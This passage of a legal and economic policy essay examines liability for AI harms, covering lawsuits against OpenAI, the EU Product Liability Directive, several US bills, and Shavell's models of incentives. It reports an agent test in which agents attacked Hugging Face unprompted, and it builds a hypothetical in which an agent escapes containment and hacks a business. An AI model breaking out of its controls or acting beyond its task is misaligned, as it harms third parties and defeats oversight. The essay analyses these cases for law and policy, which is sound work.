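| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Product liability, wrongful death | Settled before trial | Product claims could proceed; output not treated as speech "at this stage" |
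| Raine v. OpenAI | Strict product liability, among others | Pending within No. 5431 | Nothing on the merits |
| California proceeding No. 5431 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Pending before one judge | The suits should proceed together |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Misleading safety claims, product liability, failure to warn | Pending since June 2026 | No ruling by mid-November on a request to restrict new models |
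| Eight state attorneys general v. OpenAI | Consumer deception, public nuisance | Filed 14 October 2026 in eight state courts | Nothing on the merits |

Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is one of the tests for a defective design (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). They opposed joining their suit to the others, but OpenAI supported the move, and a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused the cases until a new judge took over, so the parties could not yet argue about whether the claims were legally sound. By December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

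The plaintiffs who requested coordination blame design choices that they say made users dependent on ChatGPT, including its memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to affirm users' feelings. They also allege that OpenAI tested the product too little and failed to warn of the danger. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that a later suit cites OpenAI's published rules for its models as evidence that a firmer safeguard was possible.

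Four of the coordinated suits argue negligence per se, meaning that they use breach of a criminal statute to show negligence. All four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and one also cites the manslaughter statute. The word "deliberately" could be a serious obstacle, because a company that carelessly released a chatbot did not necessarily intend to encourage anyone's death.

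### The state suits

State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties because they don't have to base a case on one person's injury. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the eight states' main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. If a company publicly says its product is safe for teenagers while its staff have evidence that it isn't, a state may be able to obtain a penalty for the statement itself. A safety claim published to satisfy a documentation rule could lead to the same kind of suit.

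The eight states also allege public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as public health. This theory is less secure. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it considered public nuisance law unsuited to harm from a lawful product.

Florida and the eight states are seeking limits on OpenAI's model development as well as money. Florida asked its court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*. The eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

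A court that granted either request would impose a safety standard on one company. OpenAI's spokesman said the company would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This objection is reasonable because a judge in one case can't bind OpenAI's competitors and has no technical staff to check whether a model is aligned.

### Mass harm to strangers

Many of the private suits concern harm to people who spent weeks or months talking to a chatbot. In the suits over shootings and the one for Adams's estate, the victims may never have used the chatbot, but in each case a known attacker left a record of conversations with one company's product.

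A biological attack that killed thousands could be much harder to trace to a developer. Investigators might not know which model the attackers used, or whether it provided any information they couldn't have found elsewhere. If the attackers had run a stolen or freely downloadable model on their own computers, there might be no chat logs.

These cases also reveal little about agents that malfunction, like the one in the earlier example that deleted the hospital's files. The closest is Iowa's separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

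On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division from developing the most dangerous systems until the companies can control them safely. The groups want a ruling before a catastrophe happens. A tort claim for damages requires an injury, so they rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Mediafax's *Google, OpenAI și alte trei companii AI, date în judecată*. The court had not ruled when the suit was reported.

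### Abnormally dangerous activities

A plaintiff who could show that frontier development is abnormally dangerous would not have to prove carelessness. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Many courts still use an older version, under which they also consider the activity's value to the community. The judge decides whether an activity qualifies.

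Supporters of strict liability, such as Weil, can point out that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably do what its developer intends, so some risk would remain however careful the company was. A plaintiff could also quote industry leaders who have warned that the technology could threaten civilisation. Although hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, only a few companies train frontier models, so a court could find that training is not in common usage.

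The main argument against strict liability is that care would prevent many of the likely accidents. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail through the Chicago area. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak, so negligence law was an adequate remedy. A developer could make the same argument about harm caused by a skipped test or a missing age check. It could also argue that selling a dangerous product is different from carrying out a dangerous activity, a distinction that has protected gun manufacturers when buyers commit crimes.

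Strict liability would therefore fit best if a model caused physical harm during training or internal testing, before any customer was involved. A court would be less likely to apply it when a criminal misuses a released chatbot. The Hugging Face attack involved no outside criminal, but it would probably not qualify either, because the doctrine covers physical harm and the attack was a computer break-in.

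## What do the new and proposed liability laws change?

Some new laws and bills settle whether an AI model is a product, a question US courts have barely begun to decide. Others would no longer require plaintiffs to prove carelessness, or would keep that requirement but make the evidence easier to get.

A hypothetical accident helps to compare these laws. A frontier developer is testing an unreleased agent on its own computers. The agent gets around the controls that isolate it, breaks into the network of a furniture wholesaler and corrupts its order records. The wholesaler, a company with 40 employees, has never been the developer's customer. It spends $200,000 restoring the records and loses $1.5 million in sales while it can't take orders.

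The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was similar. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it began during an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

In the United States, the wholesaler could already sue for negligence, but like the hospital, it could not be sure a court would treat its records as property. If the court did, the wholesaler could usually also claim for its lost sales.

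### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive, and member states must implement it through national laws. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so both sets of rules will apply for a time.

Liability remains strict, but claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. The main change is that software now counts as a product however a company supplies it, including as a cloud service, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail under the directive. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is still not a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice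 is information rather than a fault in the software.

The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market. Importers and authorised representatives are also liable, which matters because most frontier developers are based outside the EU. If the EU has no importer or authorised representative for the product, the company that stores and ships it can be liable. Distributors and some online platforms become liable if they fail to identify a responsible company within a month.

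Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers made or supplied it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable for the result.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists the new factors courts must consider, including the product's ability to keep learning after release, its connections to other products and its cybersecurity.

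The directive also narrows a manufacturer's defenses. A maker could previously escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defense if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the maker's control. The maker's liability also isn't reduced when a hacker exploits a weakness in the product. If the claimant could show a defect, this rule would make it harder for OpenAI to argue, as it does in the Florida shooting cases, that a third party's crime breaks the chain of responsibility.

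One old defense remains and could matter a great deal for AI. A maker is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so a developer could not use the defense for a fault that a known test would have found, even if the developer never ran that test. The defense might succeed for a behavior that no existing test could reveal. Member states may drop or limit this defense.

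### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, claimants who present enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can ask for the claimant's evidence too. This is narrower than American discovery, but many European courts have traditionally given claimants little access to the other side's documents.

Article 10 sets out when a court must presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

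- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that guards against that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

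The defendant can rebut each presumption with evidence, which gives a developer some reason to keep its test results.

Weil argues that claims will fail because models are so opaque. The last presumption lets a court deal with that opacity without making developers pay for every harm a model causes. But "excessively difficult" is vague, and countries already treat it differently. Finland and Sweden have dropped the requirement that the difficulty be excessive, according to Eversheds Sutherland, which makes the presumption easier to obtain there.

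These rules would help the patient in the earlier hospital example. She is a person with a bodily injury, and an agent erasing files without permission is arguably an obvious malfunction. The developer would then have to show that the agent was not defective or that something else caused her injury.

### Who cannot use the directive

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the wholesaler cannot, because it is a company. The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which would help a user who suffered psychosis after months of conversation with a chatbot. The directive excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for work.

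The rule on data is stricter than the rule on other property. Eversheds Sutherland describes it as covering data "not used exclusively for professional purposes", which would include a mix of family photographs and invoices on a laptop. Legal 500 describes it as covering data not used professionally, which is closer to the wording of Article 6. On that reading, even a sole trader who ran the furniture business from home could not recover the cost of restoring order records.

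The developer could also argue in its defense that it had neither placed the test agent on the market nor put it into service.

The directive's practical effect also depends on national parliaments, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Eversheds Sutherland reports that about two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had completed their laws. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had made no significant progress. If France is late, a French claimant will have to rely on existing French law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

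### The withdrawn directive and the dispute over reviving it

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have kept each country's fault-based rules and made them easier to use against AI companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Both businesses and consumers could have relied on it.

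The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about the withdrawal in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member from outside those parties, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. She wants a liability act that covers testing and development as well as finished products.

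Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Ramsha Jahangir notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said repeatedly that the act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that several members of parliament disagree, including Axel Voss, from Kokalari's own political group.

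There is a reasonable case for waiting, since the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026 and nobody has yet brought a case under the new product rules. But waiting won't help the wholesaler, because fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims and the Product Liability Directive deliberately excludes claims by companies. Supporters of a new law are right that the law leaves a gap for businesses harmed during testing, at least where national negligence law is hard to use.

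### Italy and the United Kingdom

Italy has adopted much of what the withdrawn directive would have required. Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, changes how claimants prove their claims but creates no new strict liability. According to Mondaq, "anyone harmed" by an AI system can use the decree's procedures, so companies can too.

A claimant with a plausible case can ask an Italian court to order disclosure of system logs, risk-management records and information about human oversight. If the defendant refuses without good reason to produce documents that the AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. A third party that refuses can be fined between €1,500 and €10,000.

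When damage follows a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the defendant proves otherwise. Compliance with the act, even if certified, does not by itself protect the company from liability. Claimants can also demand details of the company's liability insurance within 30 days and sue the insurer directly up to the policy limit.

An Italian wholesaler would therefore have a good chance of seeing the agent's logs, though the developer might dispute whether an internal test is "use" of an AI system. The presumption of causation would help less, because the AI Act exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the developer could argue that the act gave it no duty to breach. Logs showing the agent's path into the network might prove causation without the presumption, but the wholesaler would still have to establish liability under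 ordinary Italian law.

The United Kingdom has not changed its law. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the body that recommends legal reforms, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the strict liability regime in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the final report is due late that year, and the government will then decide whether to legislate. The Act does not cover damage to business property, so treating software as a product would not help the wholesaler unless Parliament also widened the kinds of damage covered. Northern Ireland must apply the new EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but had made no significant progress by September.

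### Federal bills that treat AI as a product

The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* quotes Senator Josh Hawley comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous or defective products. Some of these claims are close to negligence, as in product liability generally.

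The bill would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give victims stronger protection.

It is unclear whether the wholesaler could use this claim. The developer section concerns harm to a "business or consumer", but the enforcement section mentions only "individuals" as private plaintiffs. In 2012 the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. If courts did the same here, the wholesaler would have to persuade an attorney general to sue.

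The second difficulty is that the agent had not been released. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who builds a system for their own use, which suggests that internal systems count. But Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes one of the claims as covering defects present "at the time of deployment", so the wholesaler would have to argue that running the agent in a test was deployment.

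The AI LEAD Act places responsibility on the developer first. A deployer, which is anyone who uses or operates the system, is treated as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A deployer can also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This gives victims someone else to sue, but the definition of deployer includes people who use a system for personal purposes. Read literally, it could make an ordinary customer liable for a bankrupt developer's mistakes, which Congress presumably would not want.

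Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released on 18 March 2026, has similar rules for deployers but goes further elsewhere. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), it would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical injury, property damage, psychological anguish, and financial or reputational harm. Covering financial harm would remove one of the wholesaler's main problems. Claimants would not have to show that a better design existed if the one used was "manifestly unreasonable".

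Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years and fine developers of advanced AI at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations. Because these evaluations would be mandatory, the draft combines liability with something close to a safety standard.

Both proposals would ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. One large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The ban would mainly protect the developer's customers, since the wholesaler never agreed to any terms.

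### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill that state legislatures can adopt. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts would no longer have to decide whether it meets the common-law test, and victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. They would still have to prove that a frontier model caused the harm, which could be impossible after a biological attack.

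Strict liability would apply only to catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

- the death of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries caused by a single developer's models over twelve months count together, even if they come from separate events. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, counts each incident separately. If courts found that one company's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the company could be strictly liable for all of them, even though no single death would usually be considered a catastrophe.

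The wholesaler's $1.7 million loss is well below the property threshold. If the agent had significantly disrupted an electricity grid, no minimum loss would apply. The bill would probably cover catastrophes that occur during testing, because its operative clause makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes and does not require release. The developer might still object that it had not yet released the model, since the bill calls "development, training, and release" dangerous.

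Under the ARCH Act, all frontier developers that contributed to a model share responsibility. A victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and that developer can then seek contributions from the others. The act exempts deployers, cloud providers and users from liability under its own rules, but not under other laws. Developers may not use contracts to pass the cost to these exempt groups.

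Under the ARCH Act, a company that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of it for five years. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. The Act could plausibly have both effects. A developer can't monitor or withdraw weights that others have copied. A developer that must pay for catastrophes that occur through other companies' products also has a reason to build those products itself.

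The bill defines "frontier AI model" but not "high-capability AI model", the term used in its clauses on released weights and exempt companies. A legislature would need to correct this before enactment, or defendants could dispute which models those clauses cover.

The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) is a separate model bill for ordinary harms. It would make frontier models products under existing state law and treat the developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could share liability according to their contribution. Product liability normally applies to those who sell or distribute a product, so the bill would probably not cover an agent that never left the laboratory.

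### Proposals about agents

Two of the American proposals specifically address agents and fit the wholesaler's case better. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires a person to knowingly or intentionally do something wrong. That requirement is hard to meet when an agent breaks into a network without any employee intending it to.

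The bill would cover people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A company testing the agent's hacking ability could hardly deny that it had reason to know, so the dispute would be about whether its containment was reasonable. The wholesaler would therefore still have to prove something like negligence.

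The existing hacking law lets victims sue for certain losses, including revenue lost because a service was interrupted. If the new bill defines loss the same way, the wholesaler could claim its lost sales without arguing about whether data is property.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October 2026, addresses developers' liability for harm caused by their agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, and Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes its aim similarly. The wholesaler is such a third party. How much the bill would help depends on what the wholesaler would still have to prove. It would have to show poor containment under a clearer duty of care, but not under strict liability. Whether the bill covers lost sales matters just as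 much, because they make up most of the wholesaler's loss.

The table shows how the more detailed laws and bills would treat the wholesaler.

| Law or bill | Losses covered | Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Who may sue | Does it reach the wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, private property, private data | No | Natural persons | No |
| Italy's Decree 160/2026 | Those that ordinary Italian law covers | Depends on the underlying claim | Anyone harmed | Probably, with help on evidence |
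| AI LEAD Act | Harm to a business or consumer | For some claims | Attorneys general, individuals, classes | Uncertain |
| Blackburn draft | Physical, property, psychological, financial, reputational | For some claims | Private claimants and public authorities | Possibly |
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm only | No | Victims and the state attorney general | No, the loss is too small |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Damage or loss from hacking | Yes, or recklessness | Attorneys general; victims, if existing rights to sue apply | Probably, if safeguards were inadequate |

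The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed by then. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework. Stanciuc, citing a Politico report, writes that Altman raised it after the attack on Hugging Face and that it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That would include the developer in the wholesaler's case. But this description leaves open whether those companies would pay for all the harm their models do or only for cyberattacks. If it were only cyberattacks, OpenAI could support the framework without accepting any new liability for the deaths at issue in the chatbot suits. Whether the wholesaler would be paid would also depend on whether it had to prove carelessness. If it did, a developer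 that had followed accepted containment practices could have a strong defense.

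## Which approach gives a developer the stronger reason to take care?

A developer that thinks only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the losses the developer would otherwise expect to bear. Liability adds victims' losses to that calculation, to the extent that victims can recover them, while a documentation rule adds only a penalty for breaking the rule. The people who run these companies have other motives too, but the law matters most when those motives are too weak to make them take care.

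Shavell's comparison of liability with safety regulation, which reached the journals in 1984, shows how liability can fall short. Shavell imagines a firm that spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

A firm facing liability minimises its own costs instead:

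*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that the victims sue, *y* is the value of the firm's assets, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are identical, so the firm takes the right amount of care. If either condition fails, the firm takes too little care.

A regulator's single standard suits only the average firm. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, and the best uniform standard makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard when firms have $70,000 in assets and victims sue 65% of the time, but worse when those figures fall to $60,000 and 50%. So liability can work fairly well even if many injurers escape it, at least when firms differ as much as these do.

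### Shavell's four considerations applied to AI

Developers know more than any regulator about their own models, which favors liability because it lets them choose their own precautions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) makes this one of its main arguments against prescriptive rules. But a developer can know its model well without knowing how dangerous it is. Shavell points out that a regulator may understand a risk better when assessing it takes medical or ecological expertise. Biological weapons are probably such a case, since governments may know more than a software company about who is trying to build them and what those people lack. The developer's advantage is clearer for ordinary malfunctions, such as an agent that deletes files.

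The leading developers can afford to pay damages for most individual injuries, which favors liability in those cases, but catastrophes that would bankrupt them favor regulation.

A developer's chance of escaping a suit depends on the kind of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than the damage from carbon emissions, which nobody can link to a particular factory. He thinks a tax works better for carbon and liability works better for AI, because it is much easier to estimate how much a ton of carbon contributes to climate change than how much a developer's decision contributes to AI risk.

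Both points are plausible. A chatbot conversation usually leaves a log with one company, while a scam may leave the victim with nothing to trace. Weil (2024), a strong supporter of liability, accepts in *The limits of liability* that some harms fall outside it, including election interference and harm that reaches the victim through a long chain of causes. In his example of such a chain, a developer publishes details of its model, which helps slower rivals catch up and so pushes the leading companies to be less cautious. A court is unlikely to make the first developer pay for an accident at one of the others.

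Liability should, in principle, cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check compliance all the time. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) discusses this advantage. The saving is probably small for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to supervise and a lawsuit about the inner workings of a model needs expensive experts.

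These considerations favor liability for traceable harms that a company can pay for, and a safety standard for harms that are very large or hard to trace. The case for documentation rules is weaker because they don't require developers to take precautions.

### A $10 million precaution

Negligence law has its own test of whether a precaution is worth its cost, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned a barge that broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help from nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

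Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when B is less than P multiplied by L. The court decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, it makes sense to compare the burden of the precaution with the harm it prevents.

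Suppose a frontier developer can spend $10 million a year on better containment for its agents, and this cuts the yearly chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm from 3% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $30 million to $10 million a year. Since the precaution costs less than the $20 million of expected harm it prevents, a developer that goes without it is negligent under the Hand formula.

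Now suppose the developer is strictly liable but only 40% of such accidents lead to payment, because some victims can't identify the developer and others can't prove their case. The precaution costs $10 million but reduces the developer's expected payments by only $8 million (40% of $20 million), so the developer skips it. The developer would take the precaution if more than half of these accidents led to payment.

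A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 2.5, which is 1 divided by 0.4. The developer would then pay $2.5 billion after 40% of accidents, an average of $1 billion per accident.

The table shows the developer's expected yearly costs. In the negligence row, the developer is assumed to owe nothing if it takes the precaution and to owe damages for any accident if it doesn't.

| Rule | Cost if it skips the precaution | Cost if it takes the precaution | What it does |
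|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all accidents lead to payment | $30 million | $20 million | Takes it |
| Strict liability, 40% lead to payment | $12 million | $14 million | Skips it |
| Strict liability, 40% lead to payment, damages multiplied by 2.5 | $30 million | $20 million | Takes it |
| Negligence, 40% of accidents after carelessness lead to payment | $12 million | $10 million | Takes it |
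| Duty to file a document, $1 million penalty | Cost of filing | Cost of filing plus $10 million | Skips it |

In the second and fourth rows, negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because a developer that takes care pays nothing for accidents. But if courts make a careless developer pay only for the accidents that the precaution would have prevented, the saving falls back to $8 million and the developer skips the precaution. A plaintiff in a negligence case must also prove carelessness, so fewer than 40% of accidents might lead to payment.

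The multiplier is also hard to use. The obvious way to multiply an award is through punitive damages, which, Weil notes, US courts normally award only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. A court would also have to guess what share of accidents never lead to payment. If it multiplied damages by 2.5 when 80% of accidents led to payment, the developer would expect to pay twice the value of the harm it caused, and would spend up to $40 million to prevent $20 million of harm.

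A documentation rule with a $1 million penalty gives the developer a good reason to file the document, as long as filing costs less than $1 million. The rule gives no direct reason to improve containment. Even if the developer had promised the improvement in its safety framework, breaking the promise would save $10 million and cost only $1 million in penalties.

If the developer were certain to be penalized, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to change this decision. The EU's maximum fine, $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, could change it if the developer thought it had more than a one-in-60 chance of paying that fine. But this reasoning applies only if skipping the precaution breaks the law, as it might under the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

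Documentation could also change the developer's decision indirectly, through liability. If the records that a statute requires help victims prove their claims, and so raise the share of accidents that lead to payment from 40% to 60%, the precaution saves a strictly liable developer $12 million and becomes worth taking.

### When disclosure can work without lawsuits

Disclosure can also lead developers to take more care if the people who read it change their behavior. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains that customers need to know how risky each seller is, not just the average risk. Diners who know how risky each restaurant is will avoid the dirty ones, so every restaurant has a reason to be clean even if it owes nothing to diners who get food poisoning. If diners know only the average risk of eating out, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more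 for its meals, because diners can't tell that it is safer. Restaurants then take too little care.

The form of disclosure therefore matters. A transparency report about a particular model could give buyers the information they need, if they can understand it and compare it with reports on other models. The anonymised Illinois report on safety incidents will describe developers only as a group, which gives no single developer much reason to improve.

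Even a mild reaction from customers could make a precaution worthwhile. Take a developer with $20 billion in revenue that keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales. A $10 million precaution pays for itself if it wins or saves $50 million in sales, which is 0.25% of revenue. A hospital choosing between two agents has a strong reason to care whether either one deletes files without permission, because the hospital would suffer most of the loss.

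Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers than for their own, though some will care about strangers anyway. The restaurant example works because the diner who chooses the restaurant is also the person who gets ill. The furniture wholesaler in the earlier example was never the developer's customer, so it could not take its business elsewhere, and neither could most people who might die in a biological attack.

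When a company discloses a serious risk, investors can sell their shares or demand better terms. But investors who care only about returns will ignore harm that the company won't have to pay for, so investor pressure depends partly on liability.

Staff can put pressure on a company without a lawsuit. If it publicly abandons a precaution, researchers who disagree can protest or leave, which hurts a company that relies on a few specialists.

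Disclosure can lead rivals to take more care or less. A competitor may copy a good precaution or advertise a better one. It may also learn that the market leader has stopped taking a costly precaution and decide to stop too. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken the others' incentives in this way.

### How much of the activity to do

The risk depends on how careful a developer is, but also on its decisions about how many models to train, how many agents to run and whom to let use them. Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability affects these decisions in a way that negligence does not.

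In his driving example, drivers who take due care under negligence never pay for the pedestrians they hit. They therefore ignore the risk that each extra mile creates, and drive too much. Under strict liability they pay for every accident, so they drive carefully and make fewer trips. With businesses, the effect works through prices. Taxi drivers who are strictly liable raise their fares to cover the cost of accidents, and passengers take fewer rides.

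The same thing can happen in the containment example. Even with the precaution, $10 million of expected harm remains each year. Suppose the agents earn the developer $15 million a year before containment costs. Under negligence, a careful developer makes $5 million and keeps running the agents. Under strict liability, if it had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $5 million, so it would withdraw the agents or restrict their use. A documentation rule would have almost no effect on this decision, because the filing costs about the same whether the developer runs a thousand agents or a million.

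Strict liability has a corresponding weakness when victims can also reduce the risk by doing less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can give both sides the right incentive, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The hospital in the earlier example chose to let an agent work with its records, and the promise of full compensation might make it too willing to do so. The wholesaler could do little about an agent it had never heard of. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for harm to strangers than for harm to business customers who choose how to use a system.

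In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell accepts that courts should reserve strict liability for dangerous activities, but rejects the requirement that the activity also be uncommon, because it exempts common activities no matter how dangerous they are. If ordinary businesses come to run powerful AI agents every day, the present rule would make strict liability for running them less likely as the total risk grew.

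### Uncertainty about what care the law requires

Under negligence, a developer's incentive also depends on whether it can predict what a court will consider reasonable. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) study a firm that must choose its precautions before it knows what standard a court will apply. As an earlier version explains (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), extra precaution reduces both the number of accidents the firm may have to pay for and the chance that a court will find it careless after an accident.

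If the standard is very uncertain, the second benefit is small and the firm takes too little care. Suppose every victim of the developer's agents sues, but juries are unpredictable. They would find the developer careless after 40% of accidents if it skipped the $10 million containment, and after 30% with the containment in place. Without containment, the developer expects to pay $12 million in damages. With it, the developer expects to pay $3 million in damages plus $10 million for containment, so skipping containment saves it $1 million.

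If a firm is only slightly uncertain about the legal standard of care, it takes too much care. It knows roughly what the standard requires, and a little extra spending greatly reduces its chance of being found negligent. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of little uncertainty and genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty. Frontier AI resembles genetic engineering in this respect, since courts have decided almost nothing about what reasonable care requires of a developer.

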